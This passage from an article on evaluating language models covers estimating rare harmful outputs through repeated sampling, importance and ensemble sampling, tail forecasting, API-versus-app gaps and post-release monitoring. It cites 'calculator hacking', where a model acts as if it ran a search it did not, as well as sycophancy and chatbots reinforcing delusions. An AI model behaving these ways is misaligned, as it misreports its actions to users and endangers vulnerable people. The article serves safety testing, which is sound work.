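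Random sampling doesn't solve this problem unless the sample is large. Out of 1,000 random messages, only about 20 would be in the neglected language, and there is an 82 percent chance that all 20 would get harmless replies. Testers can avoid this by sampling each language separately, as in a manual review.

OpenAI simulated GPT-5.4 by reusing conversations with GPT-5.2, and the results give some idea of how much a changing mix of conversations matters. The worst forecast by Williams and colleagues was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had run a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later measured 35.2, about 21 times as many. Most of that error came from differences between the simulation and the real product. If the simulation had reproduced the product perfectly, the largest error in any category would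 have been about 2.5-fold.

In this case, the mix of inputs mattered less than the product, but the comparison covers successive versions of one chatbot. A company that launches in a new country or adds a feature could see a much larger shift.

### The same request, 10,000 times

Testers usually try each request once or a few times, while a popular chatbot may receive it thousands of times. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured the difference on five open models. They used 313 plainly worded harmful requests, with no tricks to get around the models' safety training. For each request, they generated one reply from the model's most likely tokens, then drew 10,000 random replies at a temperature of 1. An automated judge classified which replies were harmful.

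| Model | Requests with a harmful reply when asked once | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Olmo 3 7B, the count rose from one request to 56. The higher temperature may explain part of the increase, but the counts also kept rising as the team sampled more replies at that temperature.

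A harmful reply that is very unlikely on any one try can become likely over many tries. If a request gets a harmful reply one time in 10,000, the probability of at least one harmful reply in 10,000 tries is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63 percent. A tester who asked only once would almost certainly see a harmless reply.

The same arithmetic applies to false alarms. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000 would fail about 63 percent of requests that produced no harm, if each request were tried 10,000 times. The judge can't have been that unreliable on Olmo's replies. Olmo's result was 17.9 percent, so if false alarms were spread evenly over the requests, the judge wrongly flagged at most about 2 harmless replies in 100,000. But detectors make different errors on different models, so false alarms may account for some of Llama's 74 percent.

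Sampling more replies to each prompt reveals more prompts that can produce unsafe ones, but it doesn't raise the average rate of unsafe replies. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) tested Qwen 2.5 7B on 5,694 prompts, first with five replies to each and then, in a separate run, with 150. The share of unsafe replies was almost the same, at 7.50 and 7.54 percent, but the number of prompts with at least one unsafe reply doubled from 771 to 1,554. Of the 4,923 prompts with no unsafe reply in the first run, 16 percent produced at least one in the second. Five replies per prompt were therefore enough to estimate the average rate, but not to show that a particular prompt was safe.

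Few testers can generate 150 replies to every prompt, so Broadwater and Broadwater trained a program to predict which of the clean prompts would fail later. The 10 percent of clean prompts it ranked riskiest accounted for 25 percent of the later failures. A simpler rule, which picked the clean prompts most similar to ones that had already failed, found 24 percent. Some of these failures are probably false alarms, since the automated judge agreed with a human reader on only 80 percent of 200 replies.

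Repeating one wording can also miss harm that another wording would produce. Angell and colleagues used a language model to reword each of 309 requests in 25 ordinary ways. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, they estimated that Llama 3.1 8B would give a harmful reply to the original wording about once in 8 million tries. For the worst rewording, the estimate was 28 percent. A tester could ask the original question 10,000 times, see only harmless replies, and wrongly conclude that the model handles the topic safely.

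### Estimating rare harms with fewer replies

Importance sampling reduces the number of replies needed to estimate a rare harm. The tester draws replies from a version of the model that is more prone to harm, then reweights them to match the original. Let p(x) be the probability that the original model writes reply x, and q(x) the probability that the harm-prone version does. Let h(x) be 1 if the reply is harmful and 0 if it isn't. The estimate from k replies is

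(1/k) × [h(x₁) × p(x₁)/q(x₁) + … + h(xₖ) × p(xₖ)/q(xₖ)]

The weights cancel the bias. The harm-prone version writes reply x with probability q(x), and each appearance has weight p(x)/q(x), so the reply contributes p(x) on average.

Suppose the original model gives harmful replies one time in 10,000, and the harm-prone version gives each of those replies 2,000 times as often, for a total of 20 percent. Out of 500 replies from the harm-prone version, about 100 will be harmful, and each counts as 1/2,000. The estimated rate for the original model is then (100/2,000)/500, or 1 in 10,000, which is correct. If the tester had drawn the 500 replies from the original model, they would have had a 95 percent chance of finding no harmful replies.

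Angell and colleagues report that their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer replies. They left out requests for which 10,000 ordinary replies contained no harm, so the comparison can't confirm the method's accuracy on the rarest harms. The method also depends on the harm-prone version producing every type of harmful reply that the original can. If it hardly ever produces one type, most samples will contain none of it and the estimate will usually be too low. Testers need access to the model's internal parameters as well, which rules out most outside tests of closed commercial models.

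Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model. Their software generates many replies in parallel and pauses at intervals to group the unfinished drafts by how likely they seem to end in harm. It copies promising drafts and drops some of the others, adjusting the weights so that each group keeps its total. For example, it might replace 2 dangerous-looking drafts out of 100 with 50 copies, each with 1/25 of an original draft's weight. The final estimate is the combined weight of the harmful replies.

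They compared this with the importance-sampling method on Llama 3.1 8B, using 1,024 replies for each estimate. In a test on illegal goods, where about 0.25 percent of ordinary replies were harmful, their estimates averaged 0.31 percent and importance sampling averaged 0.57 percent. In a test on disinformation, where the rate was 2.6 percent, their estimates averaged 2.2 percent and importance sampling averaged 1.8 percent. But at that rate, an estimate from 1,024 ordinary replies would typically be off by only about 0.5 percentage points, so there is little reason to use either method.

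The gains were modest for rarer harms too. The best version of Liu's method was about twice as efficient as ordinary sampling in a test where a small story-writing model produced toxic text about once in 80,000 replies. A version that grouped drafts only by their current toxicity was less efficient than ordinary sampling. Even the best version's estimates varied between runs by more than the probability being estimated, so a single run is not reliable.

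Liu's method has a clearer advantage when the harm criterion changes after the test. In another story-writing test, the team broadened the definition of toxic text, which raised the rate to 28.9 per 100,000. When they reused replies they had already drawn, different versions of their method gave estimates from 28.5 to 33. Importance sampling gave 12.1 because its harm-prone version of the model had concentrated on text that met the old definition.

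Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, estimate how often a model produces rare kinds of text. They start from a finished reply and repeatedly rewrite its ending, keeping or rejecting each change under a rule that favours unusual text. They then correct the estimate for the bias this rule introduces. They tested the method on how often a small model for children's stories writes text that is hard to read, so the method's accuracy on harmful content is unknown.

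Methods for estimating how often very rare events occur can also give results that are too low or too high. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compares methods for estimating how often random inputs make a tiny model choose a particular next word, with true rates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Methods that searched for such inputs often found none and returned an estimate of zero, so a zero may only mean that the search failed. Another method avoided zeros but tended to overestimate. The best choice depended on how heavily the scoring penalised underestimates. In a harm check, a method that tends to overestimate may be preferable if missing a harm would have very serious consequences.

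### Forecasting from a small test

Liu and colleagues cite a figure of more than 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day. At that scale, a harm that occurs once in a million replies happens about 2,500 times a day. A random test of a million replies could find no such harm and still not rule out a rate three times as high. Some of the public's messages will also be more dangerous than any in the test.

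In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict how dangerous the worst requests will be. For each request in a small test, they measure the probability p of a harmful output and convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p). They then plot the highest scores against the logarithm of the number of requests. The points tend to fall on a straight line, which the team fits to the ten highest scores and extends to larger numbers of requests.

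For example, suppose the worst of 100 requests produces harm with probability 10⁻⁶, and the worst of 1,000 with probability 10⁻⁴. A straight-line forecast multiplies the exponent by the same factor for each tenfold increase in requests, here two thirds. The forecast probability is therefore 10^−2.67, or about 1 in 460, for the worst of 10,000 requests, and 10^−1.78, or about 1 in 60, for the worst of 100,000. A small test in which every request looked safe can thus indicate serious trouble at scale.

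In experiments with requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, researchers used 900 requests to forecast how likely the worst of 90,000 was to produce a harmful reply. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86 percent of the time. In most experiments, they measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, because measuring every possible harmful reply would have taken too much computation. They also assumed that the test and public use have the same mix of requests. Attackers can break this assumption by changing their approach when one fails.

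Angell and colleagues estimated the probability of any harmful reply instead of using the fixed sentence. They used 30 percent of their reworded requests to predict the worst case among the other 70 percent, and the predictions were close. But both groups contained rewordings of the same 309 requests, so they resembled each other more than a test usually resembles public use.

Small samples can also make forecasts about extremes badly wrong. Zhou estimated a number that describes how slowly toxicity scores thin out towards the extreme, for one model with and without added noise. With 2,000 prompts, the noise seemed to raise this number by 0.28. With 30,000 prompts, the difference was 0.009. The curve fitted to the smaller sample had passed a standard goodness-of-fit test. Each estimate from that sample used only the 100 highest scores, but Zhou calculates that detecting a difference of 0.1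 takes about 1,570.

Jones and colleagues forecast a different quantity, so these results don't refute their method. But a line fitted to ten points can easily shift with the choice of test requests. Testers should repeat the forecast with several samples of requests and report how much it varies.

### The product around the model

Many evaluators test a model through its API, which lets other software use it. But most of the public uses an app or website, where the company may add hidden instructions, filters, web search and memory. A test through the API can miss both the safeguards and the problems these additions create.

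Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, compared ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through their APIs and their websites. They sent identical prompts to both within seconds of each other, five times each. Across nine benchmarks, accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher through the API on average. Most of the benchmarks tested knowledge and reasoning, but others covered social bias and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Neither adding publicly circulated copies of the companies' hidden instructions to the API requests nor changing the settings reliably closed the gap. The companies don't reveal exactly which model version answers on their websites, so different versions may explain part of the gap.

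Testing a model through the API can make it look either safer or more dangerous than it is in the chat product. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, held 56 conversations of 20 turns each between ChatGPT and a simulated user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much bad behaviour, such as reinforcing delusions, through the API as in the chat product, where it referred the user to outside help 40 times as often. GPT-5 behaved somewhat worse in the chat product than through the API. Each combination of model and interface had only 14 conversations, and the two human graders agreed only moderately, so the direction of the GPT-4o result is more reliable than its exact size.

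*Not the Same Protector* (2026) reports a similar gap in how models respond to users who may need protection. The paper tracks a step it calls safety confirmation. None of the four models took this step in thirty replies through the API, but all four did in at least one consumer interface. Testing only the API would have missed this behaviour.

A model can also change while keeping the same name. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated their test on the same API model two months later, its behaviour had completely reversed. Williams and colleagues found that harm rates often varied more from week to week within one release than between successive models. Updates to the product's hidden instructions may explain some of that variation, but it affects users whatever its cause. Testers should record the date and model version for every test and repeat the test after updates.

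### What monitoring and user reports add

After release, a developer can run its detectors on real conversations. Williams and colleagues used such data to check their forecasts and found that calculator hacking was much more common than predicted. When a harm rate changed by at least half between models, their simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 92 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. But overall, the forecast rates were no more accurate than assuming no change from the previous model. A developer therefore still has to measure harm after release, even if it has simulated the release carefully.

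Monitoring can also cover many more outputs than a test. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of 1 million has about a 90 percent chance of missing it, while a log of 100 million should contain about ten cases. Finding those ten is difficult, because a detector with a specificity of 99.99 percent would also raise about 10,000 false alarms. Monitoring also doesn't cover every conversation. OpenAI's analysis left out conversations with attached files, in addition to the chats it excluded for privacy.

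Jones and colleagues suggest that a developer could keep measuring the probability that real requests will produce harm and track the highest value. If that value starts to rise, the developer can act before anyone receives a harmful reply. Jones and colleagues did not test this proposal.

User reports can reveal harms that nobody thought to test for. Kirgis and colleagues describe news articles from the summer of 2025 that documented chatbots encouraging delusions in some users. Those conversations were often long, so a test with single questions would probably have missed the pattern. Reports can also come from people who never used the chatbot. When chatbots gave out a man's phone number instead of the numbers of clinics and pharmacies, the replies would have looked like ordinary contact details in a log, but the man who received the calls knew the number was wrong.

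Complaints can't show how common a harm is, because nobody knows how many cases go unreported. Someone may never learn, for example, that a chatbot falsely accused them of a crime. Ten complaints would represent about 2,000 harmful outputs if one in 200 leads to a complaint, but only 200 if one in 20 does. A developer that confirms a complaint can search its logs for similar conversations to estimate how many other people were affected.
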